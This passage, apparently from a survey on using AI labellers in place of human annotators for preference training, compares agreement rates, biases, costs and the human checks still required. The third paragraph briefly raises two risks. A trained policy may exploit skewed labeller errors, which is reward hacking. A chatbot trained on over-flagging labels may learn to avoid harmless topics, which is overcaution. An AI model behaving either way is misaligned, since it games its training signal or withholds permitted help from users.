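AI labellers can agree with people about as well as people agree with one another, at least when the criteria are clear. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people judged whether chatbot responses broke particular rules, and an AI labeller gave the same answer 86.7% of the time. The researchers also report Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

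If two raters would agree half the time by chance, 85% agreement gives a κ of 0.70. If they would agree 82% of the time by chance because nearly all the answers are "no", 85% agreement gives a κ of only 0.17. The κ between the AI labeller and the human raters was 0.71, within 0.05 of the κ among the human raters themselves.

People and an AI labeller can find different cases difficult even when κ between them is similar to κ between two people. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined what models do when a user disputes a claim. For the outcome of the dispute, which had four possible labels, κ was 0.52 between the AI labeller and a person and 0.54 between two people. But when both people had chosen the same label, the AI labeller matched it only 44.9% of the time. This rose to 85.2% when the four labels were reduced to whether the model kept or dropped its claim.

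Mistakes that lean in one direction are especially harmful in training, because the policy can learn to exploit them. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), an AI labeller disagreed with people on 112 of 900 texts. It called 58 texts hateful that people had not, and missed only 19 that people had. A chatbot trained on such labels might learn to avoid harmless topics. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), AI labellers were stricter than experts about whether an answer met a criterion. The best of them agreed with the majority of three experts on 75.3% of overall preferences.

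AI labellers also tend to agree with each other. In *TaP* (2025), they did so more than 90% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for people. *TaP* treats this consistency as a strength, but it could also mean that the models share biases, in which case asking several of them adds little. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), educators and AI labellers preferred the same tutor overall, but the AI labellers' preference was much stronger and their scores correlated only weakly with the educators'.

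Letting an AI labeller express doubt may help developers choose which questions to send to people. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), the models could answer that a question was hard to decide, and for most models this answer accounted for most of their disagreements with people. The models also gave this answer more often on questions that divided the human raters. A prompt that requires a choice, like the one in RLTHF, doesn't let the model express this doubt.

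### What an AI label is worth

The strongest practical argument for AI labels is that they remove the wait between rounds. A labelling model can judge a batch of 64 comparisons within seconds at any time of day, which makes hundreds of small updates feasible. *Human or Synthetic?* reports a cost of one to two cents per pair for AI labels. At that price, labelling all 161,000 chatbot pairs would cost $1,600 to $3,200, compared with $16,000 to $113,000 for human labels at $0.10 to $0.70 each. If the developers later change their criteria, they can also relabel everything overnight.

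However, an AI labeller's information about people's preferences comes only from its training, the criteria and any examples in the prompt. It is much like the reward model that replaced the trainer in *GUIDE*, except that most of the human feedback it was trained on came from other people and other tasks. If a company's customers want something unusual that nobody has written down, collecting more AI labels won't reveal it. AI labels therefore make most sense for tasks with clear criteria where people have already confirmed that the labeller does well. They are a poor substitute for human labels when developers are still finding out what people want.

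People still have to write the criteria that AI labellers use, and they often supply examples. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the AI labellers followed nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators, and each prompt included up to eight labelled comparisons from a trusted set.

Checking the labels takes less work than producing them, and the number of checks doesn't have to grow with the dataset. If an AI labeller agrees with people about 80% of the time, a random sample of 400 pairs is enough to estimate that rate to within about 4 percentage points, whether the AI labels ten thousand pairs or ten million. At five minutes per pair, the checks take about 33 hours. Finding rare but serious faults requires a more targeted search.

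One opinion per pair may not be enough for such checks. In *CharacterFlywheel*, three people judged each pair, and reward models trained on one randomly chosen opinion per pair did as well as those trained only on unanimous pairs. But on test pairs with a single opinion, trained reward models looked hardly better than untrained ones, while on unanimous test pairs they were clearly better. With three people per pair, the 400 checks would take 100 hours.

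People also have to keep supplying new judgements as the product changes. One *CharacterFlywheel* reward model, trained on labels up to September 2024, correctly predicted 72.5% of people's choices in the September batch but only 57.2% in the October batch. After the developers added the October labels to the training data, accuracy on the October batch rose to 72.1%.
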